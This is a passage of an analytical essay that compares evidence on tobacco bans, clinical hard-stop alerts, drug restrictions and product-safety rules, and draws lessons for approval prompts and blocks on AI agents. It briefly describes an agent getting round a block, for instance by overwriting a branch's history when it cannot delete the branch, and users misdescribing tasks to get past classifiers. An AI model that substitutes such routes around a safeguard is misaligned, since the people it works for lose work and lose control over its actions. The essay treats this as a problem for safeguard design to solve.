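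| ITEC Commissioner | Vapes, 2024–25 | 95.7% |
| Statistics bureau | Scope and period comparable to the commissioner's tobacco estimate | 69% |
| Statistics bureau | All nicotine products, 2025 | 80% |

The commissioner's figures come from the *Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner Report 2024-25* (2025). The tax office's figure and the 69% appear in *The Illicit Tobacco Crisis in Australia*, by the Coalition Taskforce to Tackle Illegal Tobacco, an opposition group. The taskforce adds that the tax office is reviewing its method because its figure may be too low. The 80% comes from experimental estimates that the bureau released in June 2026.

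AAP's *New data lights up enormity of tobacco black market* reports that the bureau put the illegal share at 12% in 2017, and that total nicotine consumption rose 40% between then and 2025. These figures imply that Australians consumed about nine times as much illegal nicotine in 2025 as in 2017, and about a third as much legal nicotine.

By contrast, a government household survey found that the share of people aged 14 and over who smoke daily fell from 8.3% in 2022–23 to 5.6% in 2025, and the share who had used any nicotine product in the past year fell from 17.4% to 15.2%, according to Xinhua's *Australian smoking rate fell to new low in 2025* (2026). Both sets of figures could be right if fewer people now use nicotine but each uses more, though people may also be reluctant to report illegal purchases in a government survey.

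Sewage testing is a way to check how much tobacco people use without relying on what they admit. *National Wastewater Surveillance of Illicit Tobacco and Vaping Use Trends in Australia* uses samples taken between 2017 and 2023 from up to 55 treatment plants, which serve more than half the population. The researchers measured the substances the body excretes after nicotine use, along with anabasine, a chemical specific to tobacco. They could then estimate tobacco use separately from total nicotine use and compare it with legal sales to work out how much was illegal.

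The dispute over the cause matters because each explanation calls for a different remedy. Some economists blame the tax. A legal pack of 25 now costs more than A$50 on average and an illegal one less than half that, according to the Kyabram Free Press article *Tobacco tax cut lit up as black market trade solution*. Victoria's minister responsible for tobacco regulation called it "undeniable" that the tax was a factor.

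Tax cannot explain why vapes have the highest illegal share, because the tobacco tax does not apply to them. The ITEC Commissioner found that price did not seem to drive this market, because the legal and illegal products are too different to compare. A pharmacy vape must be reusable, come in plain packaging and taste of tobacco, mint or menthol, and many buyers evidently want something else. The 95.7% figure is also partly due to the commissioner's survey counting all disposable vapes, and almost all vapes bought outside a pharmacy, as illegal. A purchase that was legal in a corner shop in June 2024 could therefore count as illegal a month later.

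The government made the change because the older vape law let ordinary shops sell vapes without nicotine. Importers therefore brought in nicotine vapes under false labels, and inspectors had trouble telling the two apart. The pharmacy rule closed this loophole and made enforcement simpler, but it also greatly narrowed what could be sold legally.

Health groups put more weight on weak enforcement. Generation Vape's *Illicit tobacco use by Australian young adults in 2026* (2026) blames weak sale and supply laws, and Cancer Council Australia's *New ABS estimates on illicit nicotine show urgent enforcement crackdown and scale-up* (2026) calls for stronger enforcement and more help to reduce demand, not tax cuts. Fines came to A$27.6 million in 2024–25, less than 1% of the A$4.1 billion or more that the commissioner estimates criminal networks made from illegal tobacco.

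But agencies seized 2,244 tonnes of tobacco that year, up from 478 tonnes in 2016–17 and equal to more than half of all legal imports. The illegal market grew anyway, and the Border Force said it "can't seize this problem away". The commissioner concludes that no single cause drives the market. That is fair for tobacco, where a large price gap made smuggling profitable and light penalties made it fairly safe. Taxes, vape rules and enforcement all changed within a few years of each other, so we can't tell from national totals how much each contributed.

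### Banning smoking in some places

A smoke-free law bans smoking in places such as offices and restaurants but lets people smoke elsewhere. Its main purpose is to protect other people from the smoke, so it can succeed even if nobody quits.

Frazer and colleagues (2016) reviewed 77 studies of such laws for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Their review, *Legislative smoking bans for reducing harms from secondhand smoke exposure*, found consistent evidence that national laws improved heart health, but mixed evidence on whether fewer people smoked. None of the studies was a randomised trial, and other tobacco policies often changed at the same time. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a smoker can comply by stepping outside, which takes little effort and moves the smoke away from everyone else. A ban on sales is much harder to comply with, and when South Africa imposed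 one, most smokers did not comply.

### What carries over to AI agents

Addiction has no close counterpart in an AI agent. An agent does not crave a forbidden action, and it has no black market to turn to when a tool call is blocked. The high rates of evasion in South Africa and Australia are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent will get around a block. The small effects of picture warnings also do not show that approval prompts are useless, because heeding a prompt only takes a different keypress, while a smoker who heeds a warning has to resist a craving many times a day.

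Agents, like smokers, can substitute something else for what a ban blocks. An agent that cannot delete a branch on the server may overwrite the branch's history instead, and a colleague could lose the same work. It may do this simply to finish the task, not to evade the rule. Massachusetts smokers could buy menthol in another state, and an agent may find a second tool or login that the rule does not cover.

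The wording of the rule matters for the same reason. The British rule depends on whether a flavour is "characterising", which is a matter of judgement, and manufacturers took advantage of the uncertainty. A laboratory can test whether a cigarette contains menthol. A rule against "destructive" commands resembles the British wording, because someone has to interpret it each time. A rule that matches the text of a command is precise but covers too little, like a menthol ban that leaves out the filters. A server rule against removing existing work from a shared branch avoids both problems.

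Teams also need to measure the harm itself. After Canada banned menthol cigarettes, sales records showed none being sold, but about a fifth of the people who had smoked them before the ban still did. A log that shows no branch deletions could be just as misleading if agents are destroying the same work by overwriting it.

Most Canadian menthol smokers switched to ordinary cigarettes, which are also deadly. An agent's designer has more control over what happens after a refusal than a government has over what smokers buy next. For example, a server that refuses to delete the old branches could offer to archive them instead, which would tidy the list without losing anyone's work.

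## What have warnings and hard stops done in medicine?

Prescribing software interrupts doctors much as an AI agent's approval prompt interrupts a programmer. When a doctor enters an order, the software checks it against the patient's record and shows an alert if the drug might be unsafe given the patient's other drugs, allergies or test results. Most alerts are routine, but a few concern something that could kill the patient. Hospitals have used such alerts for decades, and researchers have tested some of them in randomised trials.

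### Why doctors override most alerts

Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, according to an earlier finding cited in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025). The number of alerts is part of the reason. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that 6% to 8% of electronic orders set off an alert, and that clinicians may spend up to an hour a day sorting through the alerts.

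Many overrides are sensible. For example, two drugs may raise a patient's risk of bleeding and still be the best treatment. *A randomized trial of the effectiveness of on-demand versus computer-triggered drug decision support* looked at why doctors in primary care ignored 585 alerts. In 75.8% of cases, the doctor judged that the benefit outweighed the risk, already knew about the interaction or thought it clinically unimportant. Some of these reasons may be excuses, but a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless, just as a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that Claude Code's users are.

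*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, found that the share of relevant alerts varied tenfold across alert types and settings. Alerts were more often relevant when the software used data about the individual patient. For example, a program that checks only whether two drugs raise potassium will interrupt doctors needlessly far more often than one that also checks the patient's latest potassium test.

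Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts, and 58 of them found better prescribing. In 43 of the studies, the reviewers could tell which type of alert had produced the result.

| What the alert concerned | Studies that found better prescribing |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 4 of 4 |
| Drug outside the hospital's preferred list | 8 of 9 |
| Dose outside the normal range | 6 of 7 |
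| Laboratory result | 9 of 11 |
| Interaction between two drugs | 5 of 10 |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's condition | 4 of 8 |

The two types at the bottom probably require the most judgement. A dose ten times too high is a mistake for almost any patient, but a doctor may combine two drugs on purpose. People might likewise respond better to an agent's prompt such as "this file contains a password" than to "this command may be destructive".

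The finding that 58 of 69 studies showed better prescribing is probably too favourable. Only eight of the 13 randomised trials showed an improvement, compared with 50 of the 56 studies with weaker designs, and journals may be more likely to publish positive results. Few studies measured whether patients became healthier. Seven found a benefit, but in one study an alert meant to shorten antibiotic use around heart surgery was followed by more wound infections, although the rate stayed within limits the researchers considered acceptable.

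### Ranking alerts by severity

If doctors ignore alerts because most are unimportant, hospitals can rank the alerts and interrupt doctors only for the more serious ones. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two American hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One displayed every alert in the same way, and the other sorted them into three levels. Doctors at the second hospital had to cancel one of the drugs to get past the most severe alerts and give a reason to override the middle level. The least severe alerts appeared on the screen without interrupting them.

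Doctors at the hospital that ranked alerts in three levels accepted all of the most severe ones, compared with 34% at the hospital that did not rank them. The first hospital had made those alerts hard stops, so this difference is little evidence that its doctors paid more attention. The middle-level alerts offer a better comparison because doctors at both hospitals could override them. Doctors accepted 29% of these alerts at the hospital that ranked them and 10% at the other. Fewer interruptions may have led doctors to take the remaining alerts more seriously, though the hospitals could also have differed in other ways.

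There is little evidence that ranking alerts protects patients. AHRQ found only one study in which ranked alerts prevented more adverse drug events (injuries caused by medication) than unranked ones, and it rated the certainty of this evidence as low. It was more confident that improved alert systems reduce medication errors. In two studies, the odds of an error were about 15% lower with an improved system than with a standard one.

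### A trial that stopped early

Patients who take the anti-clotting drug warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom led a trial of an alert for this combination at two Philadelphia hospitals run by Penn Medicine, a university health system. He told Penn Medicine that the interaction was "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

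Doctors may not have known that this antibiotic interacts with warfarin. Pharmacy Times' *Warfarin prescribed despite potentially serious interactions with other medications* describes studies in which prescribers tended to avoid combining warfarin with common anti-inflammatory painkillers but usually not with this antibiotic. Nearly all interaction software covers both combinations, so doctors probably avoided the painkillers because they already knew about that risk. They could therefore learn something new from a good alert about the antibiotic.

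The trial began in August 2006 and randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors in training, to two groups. In the intervention group, the software refused any order that would combine the two drugs. Strom called this a "nearly" hard stop because there were two ways past it. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* explains that a doctor could either enter that the antibiotic was for preventing a type of pneumonia that mainly affects people with weak immune systems, or phone the pharmacist. Doctors who needed the antibiotic to treat an infection had to phone.

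Accounts differ on what the control group received. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) describes the control as a "less stringent warning", which sounds like an ordinary pop-up. But the trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Computer Stop Order Alert to Prevent Concurrent Prescribing of Trimethoprim/Sulfamethoxazole and Warfarin*, lists the control as current practice, in which a pharmacist recommended stopping the combination. Penn Medicine and HealthExec agree, and HealthExec adds that the pharmacists did this by telephone. The trial therefore compared an automatic stop with a warning from a person.

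The researchers analysed 342 alerts. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Nearly hard stop | Usual pharmacist warning |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered within ten minutes | 83 | 128 |

At the control group's rate, clinicians in the intervention group would have given about 26 desired responses instead of 111. The ten-minute limit may have made the hard stop look more effective than it was, because a pharmacist might not have phoned by then. The effect is still large for a prescribing alert.

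However, the stop delayed treatment for four patients who needed it, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm, but the hospital's ethics board ended the trial in February 2007, about a month early. The board had initially objected to the trial because it thought the stop would so obviously work that denying it to the control group would be unethical.

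The four delays may be serious even when weighed against about 85 additional desired responses. David Bates, a doctor at Brigham and Women's Hospital who wrote an editorial on the trial, pointed out that the antibiotic is the best single drug for some serious infections. He judged that for patients with these infections, the risk from waiting was greater than the risk of bleeding. The trial's main measure could not detect this harm, because it counted a doctor who abandoned an order the patient needed as a success, just like one who avoided a dangerous mistake.

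Strom thought the delays probably occurred because doctors got distracted and never phoned the pharmacist. Once the software had refused an order, the patient's treatment depended on a busy doctor leaving the software and remembering to call for an exception. The agent toolkits that save a pending request until someone answers it avoid part of this problem, provided that somebody is watching the queue.

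### Comparing hard stops with soft stops

In a second trial by Strom's team, the control group did receive a pop-up, the software maker's standard message. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested a soft stop for warfarin combined with anti-inflammatory painkillers, which asked the doctor to give a reason for overriding it. The new alert did no better than the standard one. Typing a reason takes a doctor a few seconds and gives no new information, and most of these doctors probably knew about the interaction already.

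*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers et al., 2018) reviewed 32 studies. It defined a hard stop as an alert that prevents an action or allows it only with a third party's override. Roughly four-fifths or more of the studies found an improvement, both among those that measured what clinicians did and among those that measured what happened afterwards. The benefits included fewer blood clots in injured patients and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain.

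Only four of the studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops, and hard stops did better in three. In the fourth, alerts reminded hospital staff to renew orders for physically restraining a patient. Both kinds worked better than no alert, and neither worked better than the other, perhaps because staff had just forgotten and had no reason to resist a reminder. None of the four compared how often the two kinds of alert led to harm, so the review cannot show whether hard stops are safer overall.

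Clinicians' acceptance of hard stops was mixed. TechTarget reports that, of the ten studies that covered users' experience, three found that clinicians disliked the hard stops and worked around them. In one, a hospital made doctors record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note. The doctors stopped using that type of note, and the information became no more complete. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the alert threshold. In the third, doctors clicked the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when it produced contradictory records.

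These workarounds can leave a hospital worse off than if it had no stop, because false data may mislead the next doctor. Similarly, an agent's user might misdescribe a task to get it past a classifier, leaving a misleading log. Clinicians accepted hard stops more readily where hospitals involved them in the design, responded quickly to complaints and used the stops rarely.

A hard stop is easier to justify for laboratory tests, because a patient seldom needs the same test twice in quick succession. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) describes a system, studied by Procop and colleagues, that blocked duplicates of more than 1,200 tests unless the doctor phoned the laboratory. Doctors phoned after only 3% of the blocks, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years. These savings don't account for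 the time doctors spent on the phone. The low rate of calls could mean that nearly all the duplicates were unnecessary, or that some doctors who needed a second test did not bother to call.

Horng and colleagues tried a much milder safeguard in an emergency department in Boston. When someone had already ordered a test for a patient during the visit, the software drew a red outline around its checkbox, without interrupting the doctor or requiring a response. Unintended duplicates fell by 49% for laboratory tests and 40% for scans, but not for medications, where duplicates were already rare. The study had no control group, but the drop came as soon as the outline was introduced.

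The outline probably worked because these duplicates were accidents. Doctors didn't want a second test, and they saw the outline before choosing one. Most alerts appear after the doctor has decided, when heeding them means undoing work. An agent could get similar help if the list of branches marked those a colleague had changed that week, before the agent wrote a command to delete any.

Some hospitals go further and remove a test from the ordering list. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* found three studies of this approach, all of which reported fewer tests ordered and lower hospital spending. Doctors don't see the removed test, much as an agent under GitLab's strictest setting doesn't see a forbidden tool, so no order has to be refused. The method suits tests that are almost never useful. Studies of spending cannot show whether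 doctors missed any diagnoses.

### When a warning puts people off treatment

Regulators can warn every doctor and patient in a country at once. The strongest warning on a US medicine's label is a boxed warning, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for serious risks. In October 2004 the FDA ordered one for antidepressants. Its analysis of 24 short trials involving more than 4,400 children and adolescents had found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those on antidepressants and 2% of those on a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The warning told doctors to weigh this risk against the patient's need and to monitor young patients closely. In 2007 the FDA extended it to young adults.

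*Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (Lu et al., 2014) used records from 11 American health plans to compare antidepressant use after the warnings with the level predicted by the earlier trend. By the second year, use was 31% lower than predicted among adolescents, 24% lower among young adults, and about 15% lower among older adults, whom the warnings did not concern.

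Over the same period, poisonings with psychotropic drugs, which include antidepressants and sedatives, rose by about 22% among adolescents and 34% among young adults. Lu and colleagues treated these poisonings as a sign of suicide attempts and suggested that some young people had gone without treatment they needed. The researchers found no change in deaths by suicide.

The fall in prescribing is well established, but the rise in suicide attempts is not. Barber, Azrael and Miller (2014) objected that drug poisoning is a poor measure of attempted suicide, because some poisonings are accidents and many attempts involve other drugs or methods. They also cited national surveys and hospital data showing no comparable rise in attempts among young people. Lu and colleagues had reason to use poisonings, since the health plans often failed to record whether an injury was deliberate, but that does not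 make the measure accurate.

Soumerai and colleagues (2024) reviewed the wider literature in *Intended and Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*. They found 34 studies and relied on the 11 whose designs best separated the warnings' effects from existing trends. In several, depression visits, diagnoses and treatment fell. The reviewers also concluded that drug poisonings and suicide deaths had increased. Only one study had checked whether doctors monitored young patients more closely, which was the warnings' stated purpose, and it found no increase.

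The review strengthens the case that the warnings deterred treatment, but it does not independently confirm the 2014 study. Soumerai and Lu helped to write both papers, and both papers use the same disputed measure of suicide attempts. Many causes of suicide also changed over those years. Alarming news coverage came at the same time as the warnings, so nobody can separate their effects.

Even on the most cautious reading, the warning had an unintended effect. It was meant to make doctors monitor patients more closely, but monitoring takes time, and many doctors and families seem to have avoided the drug instead because that was easier. The same could happen with agents. If a prompt reads "check carefully for data leaks" without showing what to check, an anxious user may only learn to refuse anything involving the network. That would raise the cost model's f, the share of harmless actions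 that a warned person refuses, without much gain in safety.

### Smaller packs and a withdrawn painkiller

A legal limit can leave the doctor or patient with much less to decide, and it sometimes reaches the doctor through the same software as an alert. After North Carolina limited opioid prescriptions, the limit was a warning in one hospital and a hard stop in another, depending on how each built it into its record system. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* describes hospitals that used messages a prescriber could ignore or close, others that demanded a response, and others that filled in a default quantity. One administrator said the hospital had added alerts "so they cannot prescribe for more than that".

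In September 1998, Britain limited the pack size of paracetamol, a common painkiller that can destroy the liver in overdose. Pharmacies could sell packs of no more than 32 tablets, and other shops no more than 16. Many people who overdose act on impulse and take whatever is in the house, so the government hoped that smaller packs would reduce harm. A customer can easily get around the limit by visiting several shops, but that takes time and planning.

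*Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths and liver transplant activity in England and Wales* (Hawton and colleagues, 2013) reports that in the 11 years after pack sizes were reduced, suicides and probable suicides involving paracetamol alone were 43% lower than expected from the earlier trend, or about 765 fewer deaths. Registrations for liver transplants because of paracetamol fell by 61%, though the number of transplants performed did not clearly change.

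Other causes may explain part of this reduction. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007) found that deaths from several other drugs, and suicides that did not involve drugs, also fell after 1998, and they doubted that the pack limit had caused the reduction. Hawton and colleagues later adjusted for these wider declines, and most of the reduction remained. The estimate still depends on how well the trend before 1998 predicts the deaths that would have occurred over the following decade without the limit.

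Co-proxamol, a painkiller that combined paracetamol with a weak opioid, needed a stronger measure. It was far more dangerous in overdose than other common painkillers, and there was no clear evidence that it relieved pain better. In January 2005 the British regulator announced that it would withdraw the drug, and gave doctors until the end of 2007 to move patients to something else. In *Effect of withdrawal of co-proxamol on prescribing and deaths from drug poisoning in England and Wales* (2009), Hawton and colleagues found that prescriptions fell by 59% during those three years and suicides involving the drug fell by 62%. In a 2012 follow-up, they estimated that there were about 500 fewer suicides between 2005 and 2010.

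The main worry was that people would overdose on other painkillers instead. Doctors prescribed more of these, but Hawton and colleagues found little sign that deaths from them rose. Substitution therefore helped, unlike in Canada, where many menthol smokers moved to cigarettes that were just as deadly. A regulator that removes the most dangerous option doesn't need to prevent substitution if the likely replacements are safer.

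The withdrawal was a loss for patients with long-term pain who felt that nothing else worked as well. The regulator still allowed doctors to prescribe co-proxamol to them as an unlicensed medicine if the doctor took responsibility for it. Getting the drug this way was slow and inconvenient. But these patients could usually take another painkiller while they waited, whereas the patients in Strom's trial could not safely wait three days for an antibiotic.

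### Drugs with conditions attached

Regulators may keep a dangerous drug on the market because it is useful, but let pharmacies dispense it only after a condition is met, such as a blood test. Doctors prescribe clozapine for schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but it can stop the body from making enough white blood cells to fight infection. When it came onto the American market in 1990, a rule known as "no blood, no drug" allowed pharmacies to supply it only to patients with a recent blood count.

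Honigfeld and colleagues (1998) reported on the first five years, which covered 99,502 patients. Of these, 382 developed the most serious blood disorder and 12 died from it. Earlier experience with the drug had suggested that up to 149 might die. That comparison uses a prediction rather than a control group, but the difference is large, and the explanation is plausible because a blood test can reveal the problem before the patient becomes seriously ill.

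The rule also stopped patients from getting clozapine when a test was late or the paperwork had gone wrong. Missing doses can bring back psychosis, and psychiatrists long complained that the requirements discouraged doctors from prescribing the drug. In 2025 the FDA ended the programme, concluding that the restrictions were no longer necessary to ensure that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks, and that removing them would make treatment easier to get. It still advises regular blood tests, so after 35 years the hard stop has become a warning. Teams that block an AI agent's actions rarely plan for when a block does more harm than good.

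Isotretinoin, a treatment for severe acne, shows that an extra condition on dispensing a drug can add little protection. The drug causes serious birth defects, and Strom named prescribing it to a pregnant patient as a proper use of a hard stop. Since 2006, an American programme called iPLEDGE has required patients who could become pregnant to have monthly pregnancy tests before a pharmacy can dispense it. Shin and colleagues (2011) compared pregnancies during treatment in one large health system before and after iPLEDGE began. The rate was 3.11 per 1,000 courses of treatment under the previous, looser scheme and 2.67 under iPLEDGE, a difference that could be due to chance. The test can keep the drug from someone who is already pregnant, but it cannot prevent pregnancies that begin after the drug is dispensed.

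The programme has also failed in a way that any central check on agents could. In December 2021 its operators moved it to a new website, and many doctors, pharmacists and patients could not log in. Telephone lines were overloaded, and patients who had met every condition went without their medicine, some for weeks. Pharmacies had the drug in stock, and nobody doubted that these patients could take it safely, but pharmacists had no other way to release it.

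A hard block on an agent needs an exception route that is fast enough for the work. The team can wait until Monday for an administrator if a server blocks the deletion of old branches on a Friday evening, but when it blocks a change that would stop an attack in progress, someone has to be able to approve that change within minutes, even if the usual approval service is down. The agent should also report the blocked step as unfinished, so that completing the work doesn't depend on a distracted person remembering it, as it did in Philadelphia.

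## What have warnings, guards and bans done for product safety?

Engineers who design machines and household products usually deal with a hazard in a set order. They first try to remove it, for instance by using lead-free paint. If they can't, they put a guard, such as a saw blade cover, between the hazard and the person. They warn people only about the danger that remains. ISO 12100, the international standard for designing safe machinery, sets out this order, and workplace safety agencies teach a longer version that includes training and protective clothing.

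The order favours measures that depend least on how people behave. Paint without lead can't give a child lead poisoning, however careless the parents are. A guard doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it can break, and workers sometimes take off machine guards that slow them down. Each time someone uses a product, a warning helps only if they notice it, understand it, believe it and act on it. If people managed each step 90% of the time, the warning would work about 66% of the time.

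The main objection is that the hazard may make the product useful, as a sharp edge does for a knife. In the expected-cost model, removing a hazard resembles a block, because it prevents the loss L but may also give up the value B of every harmless use. The order is therefore a guide to what designers should consider first, and a warning can still be the right choice when nobody would want a safe version of the product.

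### Cars that would not start

In the early 1970s, new American cars had a light and a buzzer to remind people to wear seat belts. Drivers kept them off by leaving the belt fastened and tucked behind the seat, or by knotting it so that it couldn't retract. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), an ignition interlock was supposed to defeat both tricks. An interlock stops a machine from working until the user meets a safety condition.

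The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, required seat belt interlocks in 1974 models that had no airbags or other automatic protection. The interlocks kept the engine from starting until everyone in the front had buckled up. Carmakers had only about six months to prepare, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, and the system sometimes went wrong even for people who wore their belts. For example, a heavy bag on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting.

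Belt use rose sharply at first. The Truth About Cars' *1974* (2011) cites a study in which 7% of drivers of 1973 cars with buzzers wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 48% of drivers of 1974 cars with interlocks. Some of the others probably wore only a lap belt, so these figures don't measure the change in overall belt use. The roughly half of interlock drivers who didn't wear both belts could disconnect the device, or buckle up to start the engine and then unbuckle.

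Many drivers also complained to Congress. Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported that the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement. The final law took effect on 27 October 1974, little more than a year after the first 1974 models went on sale, and NHTSA dropped the requirement two days later. NHTSA instead accepted a light and a sound that lasted only four to eight seconds. A later survey, reported by Automotive Fleet, found that overall belt use was about 20% and that owners had disconnected many of the interlocks.

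The backlash weakened warnings as well as blocks. Congress stopped NHTSA from requiring a buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds, and kept that limit until 2012. The U.S. Code's *Title 49, §30124* still forbids NHTSA to require an interlock, though carmakers may fit one.

### Alarms that keep going

Some carmakers went beyond the legal minimum. From the 2000 model year, Ford fitted a reminder that chimed on and off for about five minutes if the driver stayed unbuckled. Williams, Wells and Farmer (2002) found that 76% of drivers wore belts in Fords with the reminder and 71% in Fords without it. Lie and colleagues (2008) observed drivers in several European countries and found a larger difference. In cars with a strong reminder, 97.5% wore belts, compared with 85.8% in cars with none, so the share of unbelted drivers was about 80% lower. Neither study assigned cars at random, and people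 who buy newer cars may be more likely to buckle up anyway.

Kidd and Singer (2019) compared persistent alarms with an interlock more directly. They lent cars to about 50 drivers who did not always wear a seat belt and had recently received a ticket for it. Alarms that lasted at least 90 seconds made these drivers about a third more likely to buckle up than an intermittent reminder did. An interlock that limited the car's speed had about the same effect. The study was too small to rule out a moderate difference between the alarms and the interlock, but it suggests that a warning can match a block if ignoring it is unpleasant enough.

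Seat belts suit this kind of warning unusually well. The alarm is nearly always right, the person who hears it is the one at risk, and buckling up takes two seconds. Buckling up is also the easiest way to stop the noise, whereas the quickest way to get rid of an agent's approval prompt is usually to approve the command. A driver who buckles up after a minute of chiming has been at risk for only that minute, but an agent can do all its damage with one command.

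People accept persistent reminders much more readily than interlocks. In a survey reported by The Day, more than 80% of respondents favoured stronger reminders, but only 32% favoured an ignition interlock.

In January 2025, NHTSA required seat belt warnings for rear seats and stronger ones for front seats. The first alarm for a front seat must last at least 30 seconds, unless the person buckles up or leaves the seat, or a second alarm takes over. Carmakers objected that they needed more time to redesign instrument panels and test software. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026), an interim rule NHTSA issued in April, moved the deadline for both front and rear warnings to September 2028. NHTSA had estimated that the requirements would eventually prevent more than 500 injuries and about 50 deaths a year, according to the Colorado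 Department of Transportation's *NHTSA finalizes seat belt reminder rule to increase seat belt use*. The agency could not estimate how the delay would change those benefits.

### Banning baby walkers or redesigning them

A baby walker is a seat in a wheeled frame that lets babies roll around before they can walk. The worst injuries typically happen when a baby in a walker falls down stairs. Canada banned walkers, while the United States kept them on sale and changed their design.

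In the United States, infant walker injuries fell from nearly 21,000 in 1990 to 3,200 in 2003, according to MPR News' *As injuries continue, doctors renew call for ban on infant walkers* (2018). Manufacturers adopted a voluntary safety standard during this period, but publicity about the danger also discouraged some parents from using walkers. The American Academy of Pediatrics says more families also used stationary activity centres. The national figures don't show how much each of these changes contributed to the fall.

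A compulsory US standard for baby walkers followed in 2010, with stricter design rules, a better test for stair falls and a test of parking brakes. There were 23% fewer injuries over the next four years than over the previous four. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that the researchers credited the standard with only part of this drop. The standard also made it easier to stop unsafe imports at the border, which mattered because all ten walkers recalled between 2001 and 2010 had come from abroad. In 2014, US emergency departments still treated about 2,000 children for walker injuries.

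Canadian retailers voluntarily stopped selling baby walkers about 15 years before the ban became law in April 2004. Yet 16 hospitals recorded more than 1,900 injured babies between 1990 and 2002, and HuffPost Canada (2015) reports that Canadians were still bringing walkers into the country. The legal ban also covers second-hand sales, with fines of up to C$100,000. The hospital figures end before the ban and cover only part of the country, so they can't show how many injuries the ban prevented.

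The US figures give a rough idea of how much a ban could add to a good design standard. Canada has about a tenth as many births as the United States, so if Canadians had used American-style walkers as often as Americans did in 2014, they would have had about 190 injuries a year. A perfectly obeyed ban would have prevented all of them, but the earlier changes in design and use had already removed most of the danger.

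The case for a ban is still strong, because walkers offer little that a stationary toy doesn't. Health Canada's *Injury Data Analysis Leads to Baby Walker Ban* describes paediatricians and safety campaigners who thought the dangers far outweighed the walkers' usefulness. Better design also leaves some hazards in place. According to *Baby walker injury, disability, and death in a high-income middle eastern country*, a baby can move fast enough to overcome the brakes, and brakes don't stop a baby from reaching a hot drink.

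### Magnets before, during and after a rule

Small, powerful magnets went on sale in the US as desk toys in about 2008, often in sets of more than 200 balls. Swallowing two can seriously injure a child, because the magnets attract each other through the walls of the gut and kill the tissue between them. Teenagers also swallow them by accident while using them as fake lip or tongue piercings.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household products in the United States, limited the strength of small magnets in these sets in a rule that took effect in April 2015. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in November 2016. The Commission's *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022) gives estimates of emergency visits for each period, leaving out products that the rule clearly would not cover.

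| Period | Legal position | Estimated emergency visits per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | Before the final rule | 2,300 |
| 2014–2016 | Rule announced, then in force | 1,300 |
| 2017–2021 | Rule struck down | 2,400 |

Magnet injuries fell by about 43% and then returned to their earlier level. This is stronger evidence that the rule reduced injuries than a drop alone would be, because any other explanation has to account for both changes. But hospitals could not identify the product in about 80% of these cases, and the rule was in force for less than two of the three years in the middle period. The regulator had also begun pressing companies to withdraw magnet sets in 2012, so some of the drop may have come from that earlier enforcement.

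Shihan Qu, whose company Zen Magnets won the 2016 case, blames the later rise on a lack of enforcement. He told Today that after the court overturned the rule, the regulator visibly stopped enforcing a separate ban on strong magnets in children's toys. When the same appeals court considered a new rule in *MagnetSafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Judge Moritz (2025) rejected a similar argument, citing 20 recalls between 2010 and 2022 that covered more than 13.8 million products. That total doesn't show how many recalls came after 2016, so Qu could be partly right. Either way, injuries seem to have fallen when strong magnets were harder to buy.

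An industry group also argues that children were swallowing more objects of every kind. MagnetSafety.org's *2022 NEISS Data* estimates that emergency visits for swallowed or inhaled objects rose by 67% between 2003 and 2022. Moritz replied that the rise in magnet cases began in 2017, before the general increase the group had highlighted.

The new rule, which took effect in October 2022, covers jewellery and other amusements as well as magnet sets. Each loose magnet must be too large to swallow or below a set strength. Products sold only to schools, researchers and other professional users are exempt, which preserves some of the uses that a complete ban would end.

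To justify the rule, the regulator compared the harm from magnets with what buyers and sellers would lose. It counted only the roughly 700 injuries a year that it could link to the products covered, and put their cost at $51.8 million. It estimated that the rule would cost between $2 million and $35 million. Moritz found this reasonable, but the rule would save $51.8 million only if it prevented all of those injuries. If it prevented half, it would save about $26 million, less than the highest estimate of its cost.

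It is still unclear how well the new rule works. MagnetSafety.org's broader count, of all swallowing or inhaling cases whose records mention magnets, fell from 6,800 in 2021 to 6,500 in 2022. But the rule applied for only about ten weeks of 2022, and it covers only magnets made after it took effect, so older sets can still injure children for years.

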